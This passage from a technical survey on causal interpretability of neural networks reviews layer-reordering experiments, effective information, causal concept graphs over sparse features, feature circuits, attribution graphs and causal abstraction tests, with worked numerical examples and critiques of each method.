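| C2 | 98.8% | 9.4 million | 37.9 MB | 99.57% |
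| C1 | 84.6% | 0.06 million | 0.27 MB | 99.48% |

C1 is 99.42% smaller than AlexNet and only 0.16 percentage points less accurate. Diallo and colleagues built the smaller networks separately and trained them on the same data, rather than cutting them out of AlexNet, so this result doesn't prove that most of AlexNet's layers were redundant.

The result shows that a tiny network can learn to recognise MNIST digits almost as well as AlexNet, but not that it works in the same way or that AlexNet would still perform well without the merged layers. It is also unclear how much TRACER contributed to the design, because there was no comparison with equally small networks designed without it. C3, the only network based on groupings that covered every digit, needed about half as much arithmetic as AlexNet but was only 1% smaller.

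### Putting shuffled layers back in order

Another way to study layer order is to destroy it and try to recover it. The trading firm Jane Street set this as a puzzle, and Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved it. The network had 48 residual blocks, each of which adds something to its input and passes on the total:

block(x) = x + W_out · ReLU( W_in · x + b_in ) + b_out

Jane Street had split every block into an input half (W_in and b_in) and an output half (W_out and b_out), then shuffled the pieces. Park also had 10,000 inputs with the original network's predictions. There are 48! ways to pair the halves and 48! ways to order the blocks, or about 10^122 combinations, too many to try.

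To pair the halves, Park multiplied each output matrix by each input matrix and calculated a score from the product, M:

score = |trace(M)| / √( sum of the squared entries of M )

The score is high when M has large diagonal entries of the same sign. Correct pairs have this pattern because training tends to keep signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the blocks. If the signal were a single number instead of a vector, a block would multiply a small change in its input by 1 + j, where j varies from input to input. If the average of (1 + j)² is 1, then 2 × average(j) + average(j²) = 0, so j must be negative on average. In the full network, this makes the diagonal entries of M sum to a negative number. Halves from different blocks were not trained together, so their products lack the pattern. Correct pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28 and incorrect ones between 0 and 0.58, so Park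 recovered all 48 pairs.

Park first sorted the blocks by the average size of what each adds to the raw input, because later blocks tend to make larger changes. This initial order gave a mean squared error of 0.0368 relative to the original predictions. He next swapped each of the 1,128 possible pairs of blocks in turn and used the resulting changes in error to rank the blocks, which cut the error to 0.0030. Finally, he tried swapping neighbouring blocks through the sequence and kept every swap that reduced the error. After 37 swaps, the error was zero and the original order was restored. The ranking step was unnecessary, since neighbour swaps alone also brought the error to zero from the initial order, after 122 swaps.

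This repair works because neighbouring blocks are almost interchangeable. If block A adds 0.1 and block B multiplies by 1.1, then starting from 1, A then B gives 1.21 and B then A gives 1.20. Each block changes the value by about 0.1, but reversing them changes the result by only 0.01. In Park's network, any remaining mistake in the order left some error, but a single remaining swap left an error of only 0.00005.

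Park's method recovers each block's position, which anyone with the intact network already knows. It doesn't show what each block contributes, and the restored order, like any order, doesn't show which blocks depend on which others.

### Effective information between layers

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, measure how strongly one layer controls the next. They set every unit in a layer to a random value, independently of the others, and record the next layer's activations. They then calculate the mutual information between the two layers, which is the number of bits that the activations of one reveal about the other:

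effective information = I( L1 ; L2 ) when do( L1 = random values )

Because the experimenter generates the randomness, any information about it in the next layer must have come through the connections.

In the XOR network, for example, if each switch is on or off at random, the unit s = x1 + x2 is 0 in a quarter of cases, 1 in half and 2 in a quarter, so it carries 1.5 bits of information about the switches. Each switch connected on its own would transmit 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, which Mattsson and colleagues call the sensitivity. The 0.5-bit difference is the degeneracy, the information lost because connections overlap, which happens here because s = 1 doesn't reveal which switch is on.

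By this measure, a connection's causal strength doesn't always increase with its weight. For a single connection into a sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 and 1, effective information is highest when the weight is about 2.72. With a much larger weight, the output is close to 1 for most inputs, so changing the input has little effect on it.

Mattsson and colleagues tracked these quantities while training small networks to classify iris flowers and digits. Effective information changed most when the networks' errors were falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once further training no longer improved performance on new examples. In many layers, sensitivity rose before degeneracy did. Layers became more different from each other in the digit networks than in the iris networks, which fits the idea that a harder task needs more specialised layers. This conclusion is tentative because the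 study covered only two tasks, with three training runs of each.

Mattsson and colleagues also added extra hidden layers to a digit-recognition network, which made it no more accurate. Sensitivity and degeneracy changed little in these layers during training, and they describe the layers as redundant. But a layer that barely changes during training may still pass on information in a form the next layer has learned to use. Deleting the added layers from the trained network would test whether they are redundant.

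The method does intervene on layers, but it has two serious limits. Random values put a layer into many states that no real input would produce. Mattsson and colleagues count this as an advantage because the result doesn't depend on a dataset, but it means that a strong connection may rarely matter in practice. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as layers get wider. With eight possible values per unit, a layer of six units has 262,144 states, and even this took 10 million random samples. The digit networks therefore used images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels and hidden layers of only six units, less than a hundredth the width of BERT's.

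### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

Experiments on whole language models are cruder but much easier to scale. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the middle layers of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, without retraining it. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

1. Run the middle layers side by side, average their outputs, and feed the result back through them, for three rounds in total.
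2. Run them in random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Run them side by side once.
5. Skip them.
6. Replace them all with copies of the centre layer.

Reversing the layers did less harm than skipping them, so layers can still contribute when their inputs come from the wrong layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that layer order matters "somewhat". It mattered more for mathematics and reasoning than for tasks such as choosing a sensible ending to a story. This may be because mathematical problems require intermediate results that later layers build on.

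The last item on the list is directly relevant to TRACER. The middle layers had very similar activations, as measured by the angle between them, yet replacing these layers with copies of one layer did more damage than leaving them out. The layers evidently make different changes to similar activations.

Tolerance of rearrangement also depends on how many layers move, which ones they are and how the model was trained. Skipping the first few layers of Llama2-7B was catastrophic. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested removing eight layers from LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The model kept 94% of its original score on maths problems when the removed layers were spread out, but only 40% when consecutive layers could be removed. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome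 the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping two blocks of eight middle layers reduced a normally trained model to guessing, while models that had gained their layers gradually during training still did better than chance.

The choice of test also affects whether two layers count as equivalent. Garcia compared a replacement test, which copies one layer's weights over another's to see whether the first can substitute for the second, with an interchange test, which swaps two layers to see whether their order matters. In Qwen3-8B, removing three layers chosen by the interchange test raised perplexity by 10.2%, compared with 48.1% for three chosen by the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were about equal (40.3% and 39.1%). A claim that some layers are equivalent therefore needs to name both the test and the model.

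Skipping or repeating layers can correct a model's wrong answers. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, searched for arrangements that worked in six language models, one maths question at a time. On the easiest questions, Qwen3-8B was right 48% of the time with its layers in the normal order, while the search found at least one successful arrangement for 88.5% of questions. But the search checked each arrangement against the correct answer, and trying many arrangements gives a model many chances to be right. Undoing a single change usually broke the correction in five of the six models. A small network trained to choose an arrangement for each question picked the normal order every time. These results show that other arrangements can work, but they don't identify one that is better than the normal order.

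Westerhoff and colleagues also found a case where similarity was informative. In Qwen3-8B, the layers' predictions changed sharply at layer 6, and skipping or repeating blocks that crossed this boundary made accuracy collapse. After layer 25, the predictions were similar, and skipping some of those layers did little harm. Similarity can suggest which layers to test, though this comparison covers only one model and one benchmark.

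### Which layers depend on which

A fall in accuracy when a layer is skipped shows that the layer matters to the output, but not which later layers depend on it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured this dependence in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and recording how much each later layer's contribution changed. A layer's contribution is what it adds to the running total. If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when an earlier layer is skipped, the change has length 3 and the original contribution has length 5, so the relative change is 0.6.

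Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the first half strongly affected the contributions of later ones. Layers in the second half had little effect on each other, although skipping them changed the output about as much as skipping earlier ones. The researchers recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts, so a low value means that no tested case showed strong dependence. But they used only ten maths problems, so they could have missed dependence that arises only in other kinds of text.

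This comes closer to a causal graph of layers than any similarity score does. It suggests that many layers in the second half of the network have separate arrows to the output and only weak arrows between them. TRACER would draw a chain there, because its rule always links neighbouring groups.

Csordás and colleagues also measured a layer's direct effect on a later layer by subtracting its contribution from the later layer's input while leaving the layers between them unchanged. The strongest effects were sparse, and some were between layers that were far apart.

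The size of the effect of removing a layer depends on both how much the layer adds and how strongly later layers respond to its removal. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the two by skipping single layers at different stages of training. In six training runs of the small model Pythia-160M, the average share of next-word predictions that changed when they skipped a layer rose from 29% to 37%. The amount the layers added also grew, from 0.39 to 0.59 of the size of the running total. When Tao and colleagues made the disturbance equally large at both stages, the average response fell slightly, so the rise does not by itself show that later layers had come to depend more on earlier ones.

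They also ranked layers by the effect of skipping them, in models from three families. The ranking stayed fairly stable, with a median correlation of 0.91 between neighbouring stages and 0.68 between the first and last. But it reflects the layers' importance to the output rather than their causal order, since the most important layer may come early or late.

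## Learning causal graphs over features and components

A causal order limits which arrows are possible, but a graph has to commit to particular ones. A single layer does many things at once, so researchers usually build their graphs from smaller parts. Their methods tend to follow four steps:

1. Choose the nodes. These may be neurons, the filters of an image network, the attention heads of a transformer (the parts that move information between words), or features that a second network extracts from the activations.
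2. Estimate the links, by fitting equations to recorded activations, by disturbing one node and measuring the others, or by calculating each node's effect from the weights.
3. Prune the weak links, since almost every connection that the wiring allows has some effect.
4. Test the result by intervention.

An arrow's meaning depends mainly on how the researchers estimated it. If they fitted it to recordings, it shows that one value helps predict another, which is only evidence of association.

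### Early graphs of image networks

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) built causal graphs of image classifiers from concepts instead of neurons. At three or four depths in each classifier, they trained an autoencoder, a network that encodes activations and then rebuilds them from the code. The rest of the classifier had to produce the same classification from the rebuilt activations as from the originals. A further penalty encouraged sparse, spatially smooth codes, so that people could view each part of a code as a picture of where something appeared in the image.

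Harradon and colleagues then ran many images through the classifier, setting each part of each code to zero with probability 0.1. They averaged each part over the image, sorted the averages into two bins, and fitted a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its parents. They measured a concept's effect by how much setting its value changes the probability of an output, averaged over the values the concept normally takes. In a pedestrian detector, a part of the code that seemed to respond to a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, while one that seemed to respond to feet had an effect of 0.0007.

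Harradon and colleagues intervened on the network itself, but they did not learn which links exist. They drew an arrow to each variable from every variable at the previous depth and used the data only to estimate the probabilities. They suggested learning the structure as a next step.

Averaging also makes the missing arrows doubtful. Suppose the activations at depth 1 affect those at depth 3 only through depth 2. After averaging, two images with the head in different places can have identical values for every variable at depth 2, but the difference in position may still affect depth 3. The simplified variables at depth 1 would then affect those at depth 3 by a route missing from the graph.

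In 2024, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, used interventions to select the nodes as well. Their method starts from one output, such as the digit 3, and works backwards:

1. Take a neuron in the last hidden layer and set the weights that connect it to the output to zero.
2. Measure how the output's score changes on images of that class, and test whether the average change differs significantly from zero.
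3. Keep the neurons whose disconnection lowers the score, which Ahmad and colleagues call critical.
4. Go back one layer and repeat, cutting all of a neuron's connections to the critical neurons at once.

They checked the method on four classifiers of ordinary photographs by weakening connections instead of cutting them, multiplying the weights by factors from about 0.01 to 0.5 over 1,000 runs. Of all the neurons the method selected in any run, 98% to 100% were selected in every run. Disabling fewer than 20% of a class's critical neurons sharply reduced accuracy on that class. Half of a class's critical neurons made up, on average, no more than 3.8% of a network's neurons.

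This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter, but weaker evidence for the arrows between them. Suppose neuron P connects to two critical neurons, Q and R, and only its connection to Q affects the output. Cutting both connections lowers the score, so the graph wrongly includes P → R as well as P → Q. The 1,000 runs could not have revealed this mistake because they changed both connections together, even as the strength of the intervention varied.

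### Sparse features as nodes

Neurons make awkward nodes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while one concept is often spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to replace them with more meaningful units. It turns a layer's activations, a, into a longer list of features, f, and rebuilds the activations from them:

f = g( W_enc · (a − b) + c )
rebuilt a = W_dec · f + b

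The function g sets most features to zero. Training adjusts the weights (W_enc and W_dec) and the offsets (b and c) so that the few remaining features rebuild the activations as closely as possible. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. For example, a feature with strength 2 and direction (1, 3) adds (2, 6) to the rebuilt activations. People name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

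Decomposing a network's activations into sparse features is always approximate. Arora, Wu and colleagues list the main problems in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Reconstructing the activations from the features leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Training may also split one concept among several features, or a narrow feature may absorb some of the cases that a broader one should cover. A graph over sparse features inherits these problems before anyone estimates its links.

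### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, learn a graph over sparse features from recorded activations. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Their prompts came from three sets of reasoning questions: ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. They learned a separate graph for each set from 300 examples, in four steps:

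1. Record the 1,024 activations for each word at layer 12 and average them over the prompt.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on these averages, keeping only the 13 strongest features for each prompt.
3. Select the 64 features that are active most often.
4. Find weights that predict each feature from the others.

The selected features form a table, C, with one row per prompt and one column per feature. The weights form another table, W, whose entry W(i, j) is the weight of the arrow from feature i to feature j. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

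‖C − C·W‖² + 0.02 · (sum of all |W(i, j)|) + 0.05 · h(W)

The squared term is the prediction error. The sum of absolute weights pushes weak arrows towards zero, and h(W) penalises loops:

h(W) = trace( exp(W∘W) ) − 64

Here W∘W squares every entry of W, and exp is the matrix exponential. In effect, the formula adds up all routes that follow arrows back to their starting point, so h is zero only if there are none. For two features joined by arrows in opposite directions with weights p and q, h = e^(pq) + e^(−pq) − 2. This is about 0.063 when both weights are 0.5, and zero when either weight is zero.

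| Questions | Arrows | Density | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 226 | 5.5% | 5.73 |
| StrategyQA | 260 | 6.3% | 5.46 |
| LogiQA | 234 | 5.7% | 5.77 |

The densities are shares of all 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries in W. A graph of 64 features without loops can have at most 2,016 arrows, so the learned graphs contain 11% to 13% of that maximum.

The penalty discourages loops but doesn't rule them out. Meherab and colleagues treat the final values of h, which were between 0.0005 and 0.0006, as zero. But a loop between two features with a weight of 0.14 in each direction would add only about 0.0004 to h, and they count any weight above 0.01 as an arrow when they calculate their fidelity score.

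The LogiQA graph is the most chain-like, which Meherab and colleagues consider consistent with step-by-step deduction. But they also report that the LogiQA prompts had almost no words, because the dataset stores the context separately. If GPT-2 Medium received only those prompts, the chain can't reflect deduction from the missing context.

### What the fidelity score measures

To evaluate a graph, Meherab and colleagues pick 20 features with many outgoing arrows and pair them with 20 random features. They set each feature to zero in the fitted equations and add up the changes in each of its children:

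effect(i) = average over the children j of i of ( sum over prompts of |new value of j − old value of j| )

The fidelity score is the average of this ratio over the 20 pairs, with each ratio capped at 10:

effect(chosen feature) / effect(random feature)

If the random feature's effect is below 0.001, they use 0.001 instead to avoid dividing by zero. For comparison, they also choose the first feature in each pair by other methods.

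| How the features were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the learned graph | 5.65 |
| Largest variance ("ROME-style" tracing) | 3.38 |
| Largest activations | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

The averages cover 15 runs, five for each set of questions, and the learned graph's lead over every alternative was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). But the result does not show that the graph outperforms causal tracing. ROME's original tracing procedure runs a model on corrupted inputs to locate the activations that matter, while Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their version only ranks features by how much they vary.

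The scores also come entirely from the fitted equations, without rerunning GPT-2 Medium. They compare features by their effects, and because the equations are linear, a feature's effect is its total activation multiplied by the average size of its outgoing weights. Redirecting every arrow to a different feature while keeping its weight would not change the score, so a graph in which every arrow points to the wrong feature could still score 5.65.

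The cap also has a large influence on the score. Random features often have no outgoing arrows in the learned graph, so their calculated effect is zero and the ratio is capped at 10. If this happened in 8 of 20 pairs and the other 12 had a ratio of 2.75, the score would be (80 + 33) / 20 = 5.65. Meherab and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound because the cap hides even larger ratios. But those ratios are large because the learned graph gave some features no arrows, and removing those features from GPT-2 Medium might still have an effect.

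The random baseline is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If 40% of features had no outgoing arrows, then in 24% of random pairs only the second feature would have none. With each counted at the cap of 10, those pairs alone would add 2.4 to the average, but the reported baseline is 1.03 for all three sets of questions.

A high score shows that features chosen from the graph have larger effects than other features according to the graph's own equations. A more informative test would remove each chosen feature from GPT-2 Medium, rerun the later layers, and compare the damage with that from removing random features of similar strength. This would still test only the choice of features, not the individual arrows in the graph.

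### How the input can create false links

Fitting a graph to activations has a more basic problem, because the input affects everything in the network but is not one of the nodes. Suppose an input X is 0, 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and two units in the same layer compute

A = X
B = 2X

Neither unit is connected to the other. But B always equals 2A, so a learner that sees only A and B can predict B perfectly by drawing the arrow A → B with weight 2. The fitted equation and the network then disagree about what happens if someone sets A to 0:

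| X | B before | B predicted by the fitted equation | B in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

B does not change in the network, because it still receives the same X. The arrow shows one unit affecting the other, when the two units instead share a common cause.

The fidelity score would not reveal the mistake, because this graph gets the highest possible score even though its only arrow represents an effect that cannot exist. According to the fitted equation, setting A to 0 changes B by a total of 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. B has no outgoing arrows, so pairing A with B gives a ratio of 12 / 0.001, which the cap reduces to 10.

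The direction of the false arrow depends on the units of measurement. A feature without parents has a predicted value of 0, so its squared value counts as error. The arrow A → B leaves an average error of 3.5 (the average of 0, 1, 4 and 9), while B → A leaves an error of 14, so the learner selects A → B. Multiplying A by 10 would raise the first error to 350, and the learner would select B → A even though the causes had not changed.

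All the features in a Causal Concept Graph come from layer 12. GPT-2 Medium computes the layer-12 activations for every word from earlier layers, so no layer-12 feature can influence another during the same pass. This means none of the 720 arrows in the three graphs can be a causal link inside the network. The arrows may still usefully summarize which features tend to occur together. Some may come from the autoencoder, because it keeps exactly 13 features per prompt, so when one feature enters the top 13, another drops out.

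Meherab and colleagues list their use of a single layer as a limitation and suggest graphs that span several layers. A learner could then use the network's wiring to forbid arrows within a layer or from a later layer to an earlier one. This would remove the impossible arrows but not every false one, because units in different layers can still receive the input by separate routes.

### Calculating links from the network

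Other methods avoid impossible links by starting from the network's computation graph and searching for a circuit, a small part of the graph that accounts for some behaviour. ACDC, for example, tests connections one at a time by swapping in activations from another run, and keeps those whose removal makes the behaviour worse. Testing every connection is slow, so later methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output changes for a tiny change in an activation.

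Sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues introduced, use sparse features at several layers as nodes. Arora and colleagues describe how the method works on subject-verb agreement. The prompt "The parents" should lead to "are", and "The parent" should lead to "is". The behaviour to explain is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Each feature receives an attribution:

attribution = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × gradient

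If a feature's activation is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and the gradient is 0.5, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A circuit consists of the nodes with the largest attributions. The autoencoders' reconstruction error can also become a node, called an error node, if its attribution is large enough.

A single gradient can give a wrong estimate of an activation's effect. Suppose the output is zero until an activation reaches 2 and then rises by 1 for each further unit. Raising the activation from 0 to 4 increases the output by 2, but multiplying the gradient at 4, which is 1, by the change in activation gives 4. Integrated gradients, the version that sparse feature circuits use, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Here the average is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 2.

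Two measures then test the whole circuit. Researchers keep the circuit's nodes, set all the others to their average activations, and calculate

faithfulness = (behaviour with only the circuit − behaviour with nothing) / (behaviour of the intact model − behaviour with nothing)

"Nothing" means every node is set to its average. If the value is 4.6 for the circuit, 1 for nothing and 5 for the intact model, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's nodes set to their averages and all other nodes kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Unlike the fidelity score for Causal Concept Graphs, both measures require rerunning the original network.

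### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs also include the links between features, but each graph describes a single prompt. The graphs for toxicity and truthfulness probes described earlier use the same idea, with trained features standing in for part of each layer and the other nonlinear steps, such as attention patterns, held fixed. This simplified copy of the network is called a replacement model. All its remaining effects are linear, so each link has an exact value:

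link from i to j = (strength of feature i) × (total weight of the paths from i to j)

For example, if a feature has strength 2 and two paths to j, with weights 0.3 and 0.2, its link to j is 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.

The trained features don't rebuild each layer's output exactly, so error nodes add the difference. If a layer outputs (5, 2) and the features add up to (4.5, 2.2), the error node contributes (0.5, −0.2). With the error nodes included, the replacement model matches the original on that prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. Larger errors mean that the graph leaves more of the computation unexplained.

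The fixed steps limit what the links can predict. Llama models use a function that multiplies a number x by a gate, σ(x), between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. With the gate fixed, changing x to −2 should give −1.76, but in the real model the gate falls to 0.12 and the output is −0.24. The link is accurate for small changes around the original prompt but may be badly wrong for large ones. With attention fixed, the graph also cannot explain why the model attended to particular words.

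To avoid error nodes altogether, Arora and colleagues used the network's own neurons. Earlier comparisons had measured the output of a layer's MLP (the part that processes each word separately), after a final set of weights has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations just before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. They then calculated attributions with RelP, which holds nonlinear steps fixed, as attribution graphs do. RelP needed one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

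In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement, and was about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features. Results from Gemma 2 9B supported the same conclusion. Both models are more than 20 times the size of GPT-2 Medium, and the tests used the original networks instead of linear replacements.

The scores are averages over four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per template and tested them on 40 others. More varied behaviour might require more than 200 neurons. The ablations test the selected neurons together, so they do not establish each link between the neurons. Another circuit might fit the behaviour equally well.

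A second experiment comes closer to testing a chain of steps. The model is asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city, so it has to identify the state and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues had studied this task with attribution graphs in 2025. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and altering these neurons changed the model's answer. This is evidence that the intermediate step is a cause of the answer, which a high faithfulness score for the whole circuit would not show by itself.

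### Contribution decomposition

A highly active unit may have little effect on an output, or may even lower it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse each unit's contribution instead of its activation. In the simplest version, a contribution is the activation multiplied by the gradient of the output. A unit with activation 5 and gradient −0.4 contributes −2, so it lowers the output.

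Melander and colleagues' method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each unit contributes to the network's top answer. They applied it to the image classifier ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs. They added up each filter's contributions over all positions in a photograph and trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive totals. The resulting features, called modes, are groups of filters that tend to support an answer together. The modes accounted for 85% of the variation in the contributions, on average across layers.

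To test the modes, they found the one most correlated with each of 1,000 classes and removed its most important filters. For "black widow", they selected filters from the two most correlated modes. Removing 2% of the filters greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. Keeping only the selected filters produced a network that accurately recognised only black widows. Across the classes, modes based on contributions identified the important filters more reliably than modes based on activations.

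In the deeper half of ViT-B, an image transformer, removing the units most active for a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these units represent a class while suppressing it. Probes cannot detect this gap between the information that can be read from units and the information the network uses, but removing the units revealed it.

The effects in ViT-B were generally weaker than in ResNet-50, partly because the residual stream carries information past each layer. Removing an entire attention or MLP layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10%. For language models, Melander and colleagues have so far measured only computing time. In Gemma-3n, which has 5.4 billion parameters, calculating contributions took about 0.7 seconds per input with simple gradients and 8 seconds with integrated gradients.

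CODEC provides good evidence about which groups of units drive an output, but not about how those groups affect one another. At one layer of ResNet-50, for example, two modes linked to "violin" picked out details such as shiny wood and hands, but CODEC does not show which later units receive this information or whether they combine it. It therefore supplies possible nodes for a causal graph and their effects on the output, but finding the links between nodes requires other methods.

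### Links between groups of neurons

A graph of pairwise links can miss effects that occur only when several neurons change together. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to keep a third active, only suppressing both changes the third. Bleher uses directed simplicial complexes to record such joint effects. The group (A, B) is an ordinary arrow from A to B, and (A, B, C) means that suppressing A and B together changes C.

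Bleher suppresses neurons by gradually changing the input. Each group gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the activation must disappear before a lasting effect appears. In the hand-built network that sorts points into quadrants, the links between a quadrant's neuron and the two neurons that feed it appeared below 0.01. A link from this neuron to the one for a neighbouring quadrant appeared only at 0.84, when the changed inputs had almost left the original quadrant. The score therefore helps separate close dependence from side effects of changing the input.

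Only 40% of the pairwise links in this network joined neurons with a direct connection in the right direction. The rest, including the backward links described earlier, do not match the network's wiring. Bleher compared the direct links in this network and a second hand-built one with the circuits found by ACDC and three gradient-based methods. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the circuit contained all the direct links. This agreement supports the direct links but does not test the larger groups, which ordinary circuits cannot represent.

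The method can also miss dependencies that involve larger groups. To save computation, it tests (A, B, C) only if it has already found the links A → B, A → C and B → C. In the quadrant network, one neuron detects points on the right, another detects points at the top, and a third combines them to detect the top-right quadrant. The first two depend on different coordinates, so neither affects the other. The method therefore never tests the three neurons as a group, and it misses the third neuron's joint dependence on the first two.

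A group can also pass the test without representing a joint effect, because the test checks whether suppressing A and B together changes C but doesn't compare that change with the effect of suppressing each alone. If A accounts for the whole change, (A, B, C) can still enter the complex. Bleher therefore leaves open whether the larger groups show real interactions.

The experiments used networks with seven or eight hidden neurons, and computing one complex took about a minute. A network with 1,000 neurons would have about a billion ordered groups of three. Bleher suggests restricting the search to neurons in a few neighbouring layers, to a circuit that another method has found, or to groups that a hypothesis about the network predicts.

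## Checking a proposed causal model against the network

Researchers who learn a graph start with a network's activations and work towards a simpler description. They can also start at the other end, by writing down a small causal model of how the network might do its task and then testing whether the network behaves like it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe three stages:

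1. Propose a causal model, for example one from linguistics or cognitive science.
2. Choose a place in the network for each of the model's variables.
3. Copy activations from one run to another at those places, and check whether the network's answer changes as the model predicts.

The proposed model has named variables, arrows and equations from the start, but they all remain guesses until the third stage.

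### The formal definition

Causal abstraction requires a translation, τ, that turns any state of the network into values for the small model's variables. It also requires a rule, ω, that pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the small model. The small model is an abstraction of the network if, for every input and every intervention i in a chosen set,

τ( network after i ) = small model after ω(i)

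Intervening on the network and then translating its state into a state of the small model must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the small model. Every possible state of the small model must also correspond to some state of the network.

Lorenz and Tull show that one condition of this kind covers many of the definitions in the literature, which differ in the translations and interventions they allow. In constructive abstraction, each variable corresponds to its own non-overlapping group of neurons. Distributed abstraction uses directions in the activations instead of neurons. Lorenz and Tull also add a stricter version in which each equation of the small model must individually match a part of the network, whereas the usual versions only require the whole model and the whole network to respond alike.

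### One swap with numbers

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that adds three digits. The proposed causal model adds the first two, then the third:

S = a + b
output = S + c

For the input (1, 2, 3), the network and the model both output 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we set S to 9 in the model's run on (1, 2, 3), the model outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

For the matching interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the activations at the place that might hold S, and copies them into the run on (1, 2, 3). If that place holds S and later layers use it, the network should also output 12. If it holds S but later layers don't use it, the output stays at 6, even though a probe could still decode S there.

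One correct answer isn't enough to confirm the proposed model, because if the chosen place held b + c instead, the network would also output 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Copying from (4, 5, 7) separates the two possibilities, since the proposed model predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and the alternative predicts 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. Ordinary runs can't separate them, because a + (b + c) always equals (a + b) + c.

With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If every swap gives the predicted answer, and the same holds for the place that stores c, then the causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample of swaps.

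The small model can have fewer arrows than the network. For example, the activations that hold a + b may also vary with c, as long as later layers don't use that variation.

### A test on BERT

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to MQNLI, a dataset in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm assigns the labels by working up a tree, comparing matching words first, then phrases, then whole sentences. This algorithm is a causal model, so it can serve as the hypothesis about how a trained network does the task.

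They used the hardest version of the dataset, which has the smallest training set that would let a simple symbolic program solve every test example. They compared BERT with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions. An earlier study had tested a network built around the tree.

| Network | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on test examples |
|---|---|---|
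| BERT | 99.99% | 88.50% |
| BiLSTM | 99.42% | 46.32% |
| Network built around the tree | 99.65% | 80.21% |

These figures measure only success at the task. To test agreement with the causal model, the researchers took simplified versions of the tree, each with an intermediate variable such as the relation between the two object phrases. They searched each network for places where swapping activations had the same effect as swapping that variable's value. BERT partly matched the tree's causal structure, but the BiLSTM did not.

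The contrast suggests that BERT does well because it follows something like the tree. The evidence is limited, because the two networks also differ in design and BERT had already been trained on a large amount of English. Both networks were trained on the relations between matching phrases as well as between whole sentences, which may have encouraged BERT to represent the intermediate steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the BiLSTM had the same training and showed no such structure.

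### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so that no group of neurons holds it alone. Suppose the addition network stores S and c in two units as

h1 = 0.6·S − 0.8·c
h2 = 0.8·S + 0.6·c

and computes its output as 1.4·h2 − 0.2·h1, which equals S + c. Swapping either unit gives the wrong answer. Rotating the two units gives new coordinates, 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 and 0.6·h2 − 0.8·h1, which equal S and c exactly. Swapping the first of these and rotating back gives the right one.

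| Run | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
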